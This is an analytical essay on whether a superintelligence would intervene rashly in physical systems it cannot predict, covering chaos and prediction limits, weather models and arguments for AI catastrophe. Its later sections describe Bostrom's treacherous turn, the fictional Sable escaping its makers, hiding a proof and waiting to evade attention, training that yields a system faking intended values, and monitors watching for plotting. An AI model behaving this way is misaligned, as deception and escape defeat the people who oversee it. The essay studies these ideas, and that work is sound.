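# Would a superintelligent system intervene rashly in physical systems it does not understand?

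## What is a naive intervention, and what is the dispute about?

In some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a very capable system damages the physical world because it acts on a poor model of it. Critics answer that a system capable enough to do such damage would also notice how little it knew, and would hold back. In an invented example, an AI system running a programme to remove carbon dioxide from the air considers releasing an engineered alga into a nearly enclosed sea. The alga grows fast, takes up carbon and sinks when it dies. The system can predict the currents, temperature and nutrient supply fairly well, but it knows little about which animals will eat the alga, which species the alga will crowd out, or how much oxygen the dead cells will use up as they rot on the seabed. A release might store a great deal of carbon. It might also strip the deep water of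 oxygen and end the sea's fishery, and nobody could reverse it. The system can release the alga now, test it first in a closed basin, or leave the sea alone.

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is still bound by physics and limited to the data it has. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stronger notion in its essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. The system it considers has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrary amounts of computing power and memory, within the laws of physics. Any limit on this idealised system also applies to every weaker one. But proof that the idealised system would treat the sea carefully would be little evidence that the first superhuman systems built would do the same.

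A system's objective is whatever outcomes its choices tend to bring about, whether or not its designers intended them. This definition depends only on behaviour, not on finding a goal written down inside the machine. The system also doesn't have to pursue the outcome at every opportunity. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward particular goals without maximising a utility function, a single consistent score over all outcomes. The carbon programme could be a pseudo-agent that tends to store carbon without trying to fill every sea on Earth with it.

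The system's world-model is what it uses internally to predict the effects of its actions. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it is applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its results stay within a fixed margin of the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goal-directed tasks. It also shows that an observer could in principle reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which is impossible in a sea, and it ties the model's accuracy to the tasks at which the agent succeeds. A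 system with a superb record in shipping and water treatment must therefore know a good deal about both, but that record is no assurance that it knows what eats the alga.

### Taleb's complaint

A naive intervention is a large or hard-to-reverse change that an agent makes to a system using a model too poor to predict the result, without testing the change or allowing for error. The definition concerns how the agent decides, so an intervention made this way is naive even if it happens to do no harm, and a careful intervention that goes wrong is not naive.

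The phrase comes from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and he applied it to people in his book *Antifragile* (2012). His main example is surgeons who removed the tonsils of children who did not need the operation, which did those children more harm than good. Taleb calls such net damage iatrogenics, from the Greek for "caused by the healer", and he extends the term from doctors to anyone who meddles with a complex system. Farnam Street's *Iatrogenics*, a popular summary, defines naive interventionism as intervening with no idea of the break-even point, past which the harm outweighs the benefit. Its example is George Washington, whose doctors took at least five pints of blood from him as he lay dying of an infection in 1799. This definition is a little too broad for the alga, because it would include a system that had no idea of the break-even point but could begin to find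 it by starting with a few litres in a sealed tank.

Taleb expected readers to think he opposed all intervention, and he rejected that reading in advance. *Taleb on Burkeanism and Non Naive Interventionism* (2013) reproduces an extract from the book in which he describes himself as "equally worried about underintervention when it is truly necessary". He thinks people intervene too much where the benefits are small and the risks large, and too little in emergencies. He wants a systematic way to decide when to intervene and when to leave a system alone.

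Naivety matters more the further the harm can spread. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish local harm, where ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is appropriate, from harm that spreads and cannot be undone. They call the extreme case ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. They put genetically modified organisms in the second category because such organisms can spread uncontrollably and breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. The alga has at least the first of these properties. They add that for some complex systems no controlled experiment can cover all the consequences under real conditions, so a test in the basin that found no harm would not show that the alga is safe in the sea.

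Their remedy is much more contestable than their distinction between contained and spreading harm. They treat global ruin as infinitely bad, so any genuine chance of it outweighs every benefit. But this rule cannot rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin, and leaving things alone sometimes carries one. The distinction does not depend on ruin being infinitely bad, and it explains why the alga is a harder case than a badly designed pumping station.

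### Three routes to a dead sea

Suppose the system releases the alga and the fishery dies. The system may have been overconfident, if its model wrongly predicted that local grazers would keep the alga in check and nothing in the system marked the prediction as doubtful. It may have gambled, estimating a one-in-five chance of collapse and releasing the alga without the basin trial it could have run. Or it may have been indifferent, correctly foreseeing the collapse but releasing the alga anyway because its objective counted tonnes of carbon and gave no weight to fish.

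Overconfidence and gambling are forms of rashness, but indifference is not, because an indifferent system has made no error about the sea. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine giving the system a perfect world-model before it acts. The overconfident system would learn that the grazers will fail, the gambler would learn that it is about to lose, and both would call off the release. The indifferent system would learn nothing that changes its choice. Better prediction therefore prevents rashness but does not change indifference, so a critic who shows that capable systems predict well has answered only the worry about rashness.

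Gambling and indifference can be hard to tell apart. Deciding whether a one-in-five risk is too high requires weighing the harm from the trial against the benefits lost by delay. The result also depends on what the system's objective counts as a loss. A system that puts a low value on fish may accept a risk that seems reckless to the people who fish the sea, and its choice is then partly due to indifference.

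Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it a mistake when an AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so, and misalignment when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their example of a mistake is a system that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. This is a case of overconfidence, or at least ignorance, while indifference falls under misalignment. The gambler fits neither category clearly, because it knows that harm may follow but not that it will. They also use "know" very broadly, to include a system that training has taught to believe honestly that some harmful action is good, so a sincere but mistaken enthusiasm for the alga could count as misalignment.

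Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing drastically reduces the risk, as it has for human mistakes. They concede that humans' good record is partly due to the high bar for calling a harm "severe". The argument is persuasive for systems that people deploy in stages and monitor, but it applies less well to a superintelligence. First, their plan covers systems around the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults and leaves novel risks from superintelligence to later work. Second, the argument relies on testing as the safeguard, and the dispute is about whether a system acting on its own would choose to test.

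There is also a way to kill the fishery that involves no settled judgement of any kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to AI models repeatedly, as a rule at least 30 times each, and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error-incoherence. It runs from 0, where the model fails the same way every time, to 1, where no failure is consistent. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the failures of several models from 2025 became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one model family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent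 on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

For the alga, this would mean a system that orders the basin trial in 95 runs out of 100 and releases the alga in the other five. Averaging many answers to the same question cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number averaged, but this is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. A system could still average its deliberations before a single large decision, so averaging might work for the release. The result is only weak evidence against indifference, because the tasks had clear right answers and well-specified goals, and according to the paper, consistent error should dominate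 where the training objective is badly specified.

### Ignorance that the system can see

Known ignorance is uncertainty that a system represents and can take into account. For example, the alga programme holds a wide range of estimates for how much oxygen the rotting cells will use, and it can use that range to evaluate a trial. Unrecognised ignorance is error that the system does not represent, because the true explanation is missing from the possibilities it considers. To the system, a forecast with this flaw looks the same as a sound one. This would happen if a bacterium in the sediment turned the dead alga into a toxin and none of the system's hypotheses included that bacterium.

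A system can partly guard against ignorance it does not recognise. It can notice that past models of enclosed seas failed in ways their builders had not listed, and widen its estimates. It can also run the basin trial partly to look for effects it did not anticipate. Neither step identifies the missing explanation, and the trial helps only if the bacterium is present in the basin. A gamble involves ignorance the system knows about, while the kind of overconfidence that honest self-inspection cannot catch involves ignorance it does not recognise.

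In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes caution as testing an intervention before committing to it, taking a small step, pausing to see what unfolds and how others react, and then reassessing. He thinks caution often follows from intellectual humility, though designers could probably instil it directly. That makes it something to aim for in design, and he does not claim that intelligence alone produces caution.

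A cautious system differs from a timid one, which would leave the sea alone even if the evidence showed that the sea was dying and the alga would save it. Caution also differs from benevolence. The carbon programme could run a year of careful trials only to make sure that the alga survives, and then wipe out the fishery as planned, because testing protects whatever the system values. Schwitzgebel also wants a cautious system to seek the approval of others, and that requirement would give the people on the shore a say.

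### The two positions

A superintelligence is "willing" to release the alga, in the sense used here, if it would do so in those circumstances. The word does not imply that the system is conscious, has desires or feels reckless.

One side claims that capable systems will still make serious mistakes at the edge of their ability. The online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues along these lines. On this view, greater ability moves the edge but doesn't remove it. A system that finds ponds easy to manage will move on to seas, and with each such step it faces problems where its earlier successes guide it least and its mistakes do the most damage.

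The opposing claim is that a more capable system would also be more cautious. Judging the limits of a model is a cognitive task, and a superintelligence by definition outperforms people at nearly all of those. A trial usually uses few resources compared with what a ruined project would waste, so almost any objective gives a reason to run one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised this kind of objection to stories in which brilliant machines make elementary blunders. Skill can also make up for weak prediction. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* at the forum LessWrong observed that an expert pinball player avoids chaotic states and keeps the machine in states where the player can still act.

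The second claim is strongest where a system knows what it is unsure of and can plan around it, while the first is strongest where the system doesn't recognise its ignorance and so has no particular warning. The claims are also about different things. Suppose a new system releases untested organisms a tenth as often as its predecessor, but into seas instead of ponds. The new system is more careful by any ordinary standard, but its expected damage may still be greater.

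## Would a superintelligence meet physical systems it cannot predict?

Both positions assume that a superintelligence would still be ignorant of something important. If it could predict a sea as reliably as engineers predict the load on a bridge, it would have little occasion to be rash or careful. More thought or data would remove some of its ignorance. The best-known argument that some ignorance would remain comes from chaos theory.

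### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, two states that start almost identical soon become very different. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or the butterfly effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. A chaotic system can follow exact laws with no randomness, but a forecaster who knows those laws perfectly will still go wrong, because nobody can measure the starting state perfectly.

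The Lyapunov time, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the time a small error needs to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so

prediction horizon = Lyapunov time × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast horizon only slightly. Instruments a thousand times more precise make the ratio a thousand times larger, and ln 1000 is about 6.9, so the horizon lengthens by about 6.9 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is a day, each thousandfold improvement adds about a week.

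Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a ball bouncing between three discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next. A ball slightly off its expected path hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball crosses the gap, its position error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the gap and R the radius, so the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss the next disc altogether. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents any real improvement on atomic precision, since fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however powerful its computers, could predict the path for more than 12 bounces. With a launch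 accurate only to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, a thousand times less precise, the path can still be predicted for between seven and eight bounces.

A larger simulation does not solve the problem either. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* lists the sources of forecast error besides the initial measurement: every theory is untested outside some range of conditions, every numerical method is slightly inexact, and outside forces act on every real system. The blog post *How chaotic is chaos?* applies the point to machine learning, calling accurate forecasts of a chaotic system "pretty dubious" beyond one Lyapunov time, even from a model trained to an error of 10⁻⁸. This is too pessimistic according to the formula. If 10⁻⁸ is a fraction of the system's full range, a single error of that size takes about 18 Lyapunov times to grow as large as the range, though a learned model also makes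 new errors at every step.

### What AI Impacts claimed, and the replies

The pinball calculation is from a group of pages that AI Impacts published in 2023, which extend the reasoning to more important systems. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) treats weather as the classic case. It suggests that food webs with many species are probably chaotic too, though chaos in the web is hard to separate from chaos in the surrounding environment. The point about food webs applies directly to the alga. Convection in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos would not prevent earthquake prediction. Earthquakes are hard to predict because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure and because rock breaks far faster than the mantle moves.

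*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews experiments on chaos at every scale from molecules to traffic. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at retinas. Above nine flashes a second the response repeated only on every second flash, above 12 only on every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. The evidence for whole brains is weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but specialists disagree about normal activity. AI Impacts still concludes that, wherever a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. This limit applies to exact behaviour, and AI Impacts accepts that people are often easy to predict in broader ways.

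In these pages, AI Impacts does not claim that chaos makes intelligence useless or keeps superintelligence close to the human level. It considers Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, and thinks this conclusion is unlikely. It describes its list of arguments affected by chaos as a starting point for discussion.

A standard objection is that chaotic systems can still be predicted statistically. We can forecast that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't forecast its weather on a given day next July. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concedes this for relatively simple chaotic systems but gives two exceptions. In a non-stationary system, the statistics drift unpredictably. A multistable system has several long-run patterns, and its starting state determines which one it follows. For example,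 an enclosed sea that can settle into either an oxygen-rich or an oxygen-starved state would be multistable, and its past average would be a poor guide to what happens after a large disturbance.

A LessWrong reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* raised a different objection, that a system unpredictable to one observer may be partly predictable to another who collects and processes more information. A commenter on the pinball essay noted that a coin toss is random to a person but not to a robot watching through a high-speed camera. Under the horizon formula, a better-informed observer can predict further ahead, with logarithmic gains. But chaos theory gives only the limit on prediction, not how far short of it people now fall. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument proves too much, because the same premises would show that humans cannot plan either.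 To conclude that a superintelligence would gain little, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, which nobody has done.

### Have machine-learned weather models moved the limit?

The horizon formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a 1969 proposal by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz about flows with many scales of motion. He suggested that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, so reducing the initial error cannot extend forecasts of such a flow beyond a finite horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to the forecast and each further one adds half as much as the one before. The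 total gain would never exceed eight days. Meteorologists have long put the practical limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge that limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned from past records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the recorded weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average. When they optimised 61 of the forecasts over 32 days, those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They think the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable at large scales, and that fast-growing small errors may affect large weather systems only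 weakly.

Nobody can forecast with this method, because it needs the outcome in advance. After watching a pinball bounce 20 times, a physicist could compute a launch position that reproduces the whole path in a simulation, but that position would have more decimal places than anyone could have measured. The weather results hint at the same need for precision. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days when they used 32-bit numbers, because longer windows required ever finer adjustments, and they needed 64-bit numbers to reach 32 days. Some of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. When they fed the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, a learned model of a different design, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

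A more basic difficulty is that small errors grow too slowly at first in these models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this after comparing four learned models with a conventional physics-based one. The evidence is fairly thin, because every forecast started from the same day in June 2021. Also, at scales of about 400 km, the spread between forecasts in three of the learned models had no room to grow from the start, so only the fourth, NeuralGCM, clearly showed the problem at that scale.

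Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that one cause is training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, but errors in these networks grew about eight times too slowly. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the explosive growth of errors but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps and for two days with one-hour steps, at which small errors grew much faster.

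A model in which small errors grow too slowly is poorly suited to testing whether small errors limit how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. The limit on forecasts made before the weather occurs has therefore not moved to a month. However, Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against real weather, and their result makes it less certain that two weeks is a fixed property of the atmosphere at large scales.

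### Control without long-range prediction

The strongest reply to the pinball argument is that experts can keep a ball in play for days. They do this, as Heninger notes, by avoiding the chaotic states. Limits on predicting the ball's path therefore don't limit a player's score.

Feedback explains why. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back into line after every bounce. Each error would grow for only one bounce, so it would stay at about half a millimetre however long the game lasted. Without the nudges, the same initial error would exceed the radius of a disc after four bounces. The player only needs to predict the ball's path until the next correction. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter made the more general point that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention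 can substitute for one another. The plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds, yet fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place.

Sensitivity can even help the controller, since a system that magnifies tiny disturbances also magnifies tiny corrections. But the controller has to keep monitoring the system and correcting it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussions noted that a chaotic system can't be controlled once the connection is lost, and that other controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel a well-chosen intervention. AI Impacts likewise notes that anyone seeding clouds to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily.

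*Chaos in Humans* states two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to supply an input of the same kind as the disturbances, and it must act faster than the Lyapunov time. A release of the alga meets neither condition if oxygen starts to fall a year later, when the cells are everywhere and nothing can remove them. Hourly water samples would record the collapse but could not stop it. A slow change is manageable when there is an early warning and the operator can undo the change, as when a reservoir fills over several months. Feedback fails when the warning comes too late to correct the problem, or when the first mistake is permanent. An agent then needs either a forecast it can trust or a plan that avoids the unpredictable system, such as growing the alga in closed tanks instead of the sea.

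### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Much of the uncertainty about the sea in the carbon programme comes from missing observations, not from chaos. For example, nobody has checked which bacteria live in the sediment, and no amount of reasoning about currents will identify them.

Commenters on the pinball essay disagreed about how far intelligence can replace such observations. One argued that a system that has read everything people have written still inherits the imprecision of their measurements, and needs tools and experiments to do better. Another answered that a program can learn to play the board game Go better than any human even if it can't tell from a position which of two professionals will win. The first replied that Go has complete rules and that players can see the whole position. That reply seems right for the alga. The rules of Go determine the result of every move, so a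 system can improve by playing itself, but it can't discover an unrecorded bacterium by simulating a sea that doesn't contain it.

Intelligence still reduces the number of experiments needed. A third commenter recalled that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more, which is hard to shorten. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, a website that summarises an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists experiments that take real time first among the limits on what even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve. If a seabed takes five years to respond, a direct test takes five years too. A quicker test depends on a theory of what speeding up the process changes, and that theory may be wrong in the same place as the original model. Trials can also do damage, so a separate problem is how to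 learn without causing the ruin one is trying to avoid.

### Rivals of equal ability

The sea may also depend on the decisions of another superintelligence, such as one that manages the farms whose fertiliser washes into it. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel argues that the only way to predict such a system may be to carry out all of its reasoning. If both systems are already using their full capacity and each is responding to the other, neither can carry out the other's reasoning in time.

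Even a perfect copy of the rival might not be enough to predict it. Computers round off numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and parallel hardware doesn't always add in the same order. According to *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025), the chaotic dynamics of deep neural networks amplify these small differences into unpredictable behaviour. An operator could prevent much of this by fixing the order of operations, though that would slow the system somewhat. But a rival could also make itself unpredictable on purpose by basing its choices on a good source of random numbers.

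These limits apply much more to a rival's particular moves than to its aims. A beginner playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make. Similarly, the carbon programme might predict that the farm manager will protect its harvest, but not what it will spread on the fields in March. Even this kind of regularity can vanish when others exploit it. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because traders who find a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears.

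### Which ignorance would the system notice?

A forecaster can estimate a prediction horizon by running the same model from many slightly different starting states and measuring how fast the results spread apart. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) claims that an algorithmic agent cannot in general compute its own maximal prediction horizon. Even if this is true, a procedure that fails for some systems may still give good estimates for a particular fluid or machine. A more practical danger is that forecasts spread too slowly in weather models that lack the small scales, so a system that trusted the spread would overestimate how far ahead it could predict.

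Weather forecasters find such a fault within days, because they can check their forecasts against the weather that follows. Faults in predicting other turbulent flows, people's moment-to-moment behaviour, or an active rival also show up quickly. All of these would stay unpredictable in detail, but they would surprise a capable system often enough for it to learn how little it can foresee. It could also list much of what it has never measured, such as what lives in a sediment nobody has sampled.

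Slow systems that have shown only one of their possible states are the most likely to remain poorly understood without anyone realising it. A sea that has held plenty of oxygen for as long as anyone has measured it may also have an oxygen-starved state. A model fitted to those measurements could pass every test they allow, and its forecast for the alga would look as reliable as its forecast for next year's temperature.

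## Do arguments for AI catastrophe need the system to act rashly?

In most of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe, the system predicts the results of its actions well, and those results are bad for people because its objective gives people little or no weight. Even a very capable system could fail to predict how a sea with an undiscovered oxygen-starved state would behave, but the best-known arguments don't rely on surprises of that kind.

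### Patient systems

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn". While an AI system is weak, it cooperates, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough to prevail, it stops cooperating without warning and starts reshaping the world to suit its objective. Suppose the carbon programme's objective favours filling every sea with the alga. If it tried this in its first year, its operators would switch it off. It therefore runs proper basin trials, reports the results accurately and earns control of more water, until nobody can stop it.

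Bostrom thinks that making a system more capable could make it safer up to a pivot point and more dangerous after that. Before the pivot point, operators would for years see accidents become rarer with each more capable version, and they would reasonably conclude that capability makes such systems safe.

The turn can happen without earlier deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system aims to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can only do this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and it does so because this achieves the goal more reliably. It has made no mistake about brains, and it may also know that the sponsor would have refused, but its goal was only to make the sponsor happy.

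Rashness would make a treacherous turn less likely to succeed. A rash system would overreach while people could still correct it, and after seeing it fail, they would be warier of later versions. Some critics object that current language models behave well because they do what people want, not as part of a plan. They may be right, but a patient system and a benign one would both behave well at this stage, so good behaviour alone doesn't show which kind a system is, and it isn't evidence that a treacherous turn is coming.

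AI Impacts breaks the wider case for extinction-level risk into three premises, which are that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that together such systems will be able to take control of the future. None of these premises involves errors about the physical world. AI Impacts also illustrates how conflict can arise without error. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each person has a reason to take what the other needs.

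Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this danger at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The book includes a story about Sable, an AI model that escapes from the company that trained it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable tries to make itself more intelligent but finds that the available training method would change its goals. It waits about three years, until it understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing those goals. Meanwhile, it keeps enough human workers alive to run the infrastructure it depends on. AI in Context, which made a video retelling the story, quotes a passage from the book in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but withholds the proof to avoid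 attention.

At the end of the story, fusion reactors multiply until their waste heat boils the oceans. People may die as a side effect, though Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would more likely kill them deliberately. Boiling the oceans is a vast and irreversible intervention, but it isn't naive, because the system expects the oceans to boil and uses them as coolant.

The book's forecast relies on the system being competent. On the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares a superintelligence with a strong chess program. A more capable system is harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach its goal. A system that often misjudged the physical world would be less certain to do so, so evidence that superintelligences would be rash would count against this forecast. A rash system could still do great harm in other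 ways.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI system acceptable goals, whether a system with bad goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before such a system exists. Kraus notes that Sable succeeds partly because its makers ignore warning signs and guard its software badly. Cheap language models could continuously review a more capable system's memory and messages for signs of plotting, and a rogue system might also face billions of other capable AI agents. Proving that Sable is careful would answer none of these objections. A careful system might even be easier to deter, since if it acts only when it expects to succeed, it could keep waiting as long as people kept its chances low.

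The abilities needed for caution may also be hard to separate from those that make a system dangerous. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. If so, a system that can plan five years of trials for a carbon programme can also pursue its objective for five years against opposition.

### Russell's missing oxygen

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines people asking a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The system develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry through a very fast reaction between sea and air. But the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. A quarter is too little to suffocate them, since it would leave people at sea level with about as much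 oxygen as residents of Bogotá, high in the Andes, breathe now. A larger loss would be fatal, though, so the argument does not depend on the exact amount.

Russell argues that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The system doesn't prefer extremes as such, but if changing a variable helps the objective even slightly, and the objective doesn't penalise the change, the system has no reason to stop partway.

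A toy version shows how this works. Let d be the dose of catalyst, from 0 to 1. Suppose the improvement in acidity equals d, and the share of oxygen left in the air is 1 − 0.25d. If the objective is acidity alone, the best dose is 1. Now suppose the designers add oxygen to the objective with weight w:

objective = d + w(1 − 0.25d) = w + d(1 − 0.25w)

In this linear case, the best dose is still 1 for any w below 4 and drops to 0 once w is above 4, so a little concern for oxygen doesn't change the dose. A better world-model wouldn't change it either, because the system already knows exactly how much oxygen each dose consumes.

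On this reading the system is indifferent, but in the same story it could instead be ignorant. Perhaps its objective included breathable air, but its model of the reaction left out the demand for oxygen. In that case a careful system would have tested the catalyst in a sealed tank of seawater and measured the oxygen in the air above it. The oxygen level would have fallen, and the system would have abandoned the plan.

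A third possibility, between these two, is that the system doesn't know about the harm because its objective gave it little reason to look. If the objective ignores oxygen, the system's tank trial could test acidity thoroughly and never include an oxygen sensor. The fault is in the objective, because the system would still release the catalyst if it had a perfect world-model. A more careful trial of the same kind would not reveal the harm, since it would still be designed to find dangers that matter to that objective.

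### Brilliant and foolish at once

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls scenarios of this kind self-refuting. The machine in them could turn one element into another and re-engineer the human brain, yet it would be "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders". Its designers would also have to be clever enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means, so engineers could not build a highly intelligent machine and forget to add these abilities.

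Richard Loosemore, another critic of these scenarios, has argued that the mistake could not be confined to one instruction. A machine that confused making people happy with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand other things just as badly, such as what a million amps would do to its own circuits, so it would fail long before it became powerful.

Both objections work well against arguments that assume the system is ignorant of something obvious. The usual reply, which Rob Bensinger has explained with a wish-granting genie, is that the system may understand the harm and cause it anyway. Its world-model may accurately describe what people want while its objective refers to something else. "Understand" here means only that the world-model predicts the harm.

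Bensinger argues that people can't just tell the system to do what they mean, because they have to set its objective early, when it is too simple to understand such an instruction. A later version might predict exactly how much its makers will regret their choice, but it would change course only if its objective already gave weight to their regrets.

This answer has held up less well than the distinction behind it, because it assumes that programmers write the objective by hand. Large language models instead learn a great deal from text about what people want, before developers train them for particular tasks. AI Impacts thinks learned objectives could be fairly close to human values. Image generators trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned values equally well might not leave out anything vital. AI Impacts allows for one serious exception, which is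 that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real objective could then be almost anything.

Pinker's own examples support the reply better than they support his objection. In one of them, an AI system maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town, indifferent to the people who drown. The charge of elementary blundering doesn't apply to that indifference. Pinker also argues that goals are separate from intelligence, so a clever machine wouldn't necessarily want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't necessarily want to spare the town. Even his account of intelligence allows a system to be brilliant in some areas and ignorant in others. He describes intelligence as a collection of separate skills and bodies of knowledge, each acquired by engaging with one part of the world at a time, so a system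 built this way could be superb at chemistry and know little about fisheries.

Anyone who argues for catastrophe without assuming that the system is rash cannot cite blunders by machines as support. The argument then depends on whether training produces objectives that give no weight to people, and on whether a system with such an objective could achieve it despite human resistance.

Ignorance and indifference also call for different safeguards. If a system predicts that it will flood the town, people might discover the prediction by questioning the system or inspecting its internal workings. If the system is ignorant, it has made no such prediction, and only a test or an outside expert can reveal the danger. Pinker is right that engineers test their machines, and he notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks.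 Testing should catch much of the ignorance and any indifference that is visible in the system's behaviour, but it would not catch a system that behaves well until the tests are over.

### Care for an objective and care for people

Much of the disagreement comes from using "careful" in two senses. A system can be careful to avoid mistakes that would set back its own objective, or it can be careful in the sense that it counts harm to people as a reason against an action. Almost any objective gives a system reason to be careful in the first sense, but the second requires an objective that gives people some weight.

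A system that cares about its objective still protects people while their interests overlap with its own. Suppose local fishermen service the carbon programme's sensors, and their port supplies its spare parts. A collapse of the fishery would interrupt the carbon work, so the system has a reason to prevent it. That reason disappears once the programme has its own boats and workshops. Sable likewise protects its human workers only while it needs them.

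Similarly, a careful system avoids irreversible damage that would close off choices it may find useful later, but it judges usefulness by its own objective. The carbon programme might preserve some fish in case their genes help the alga. A few frozen samples would be enough for that, and they would be no use to the people who depend on the sea.

### Arguments that do rest on error

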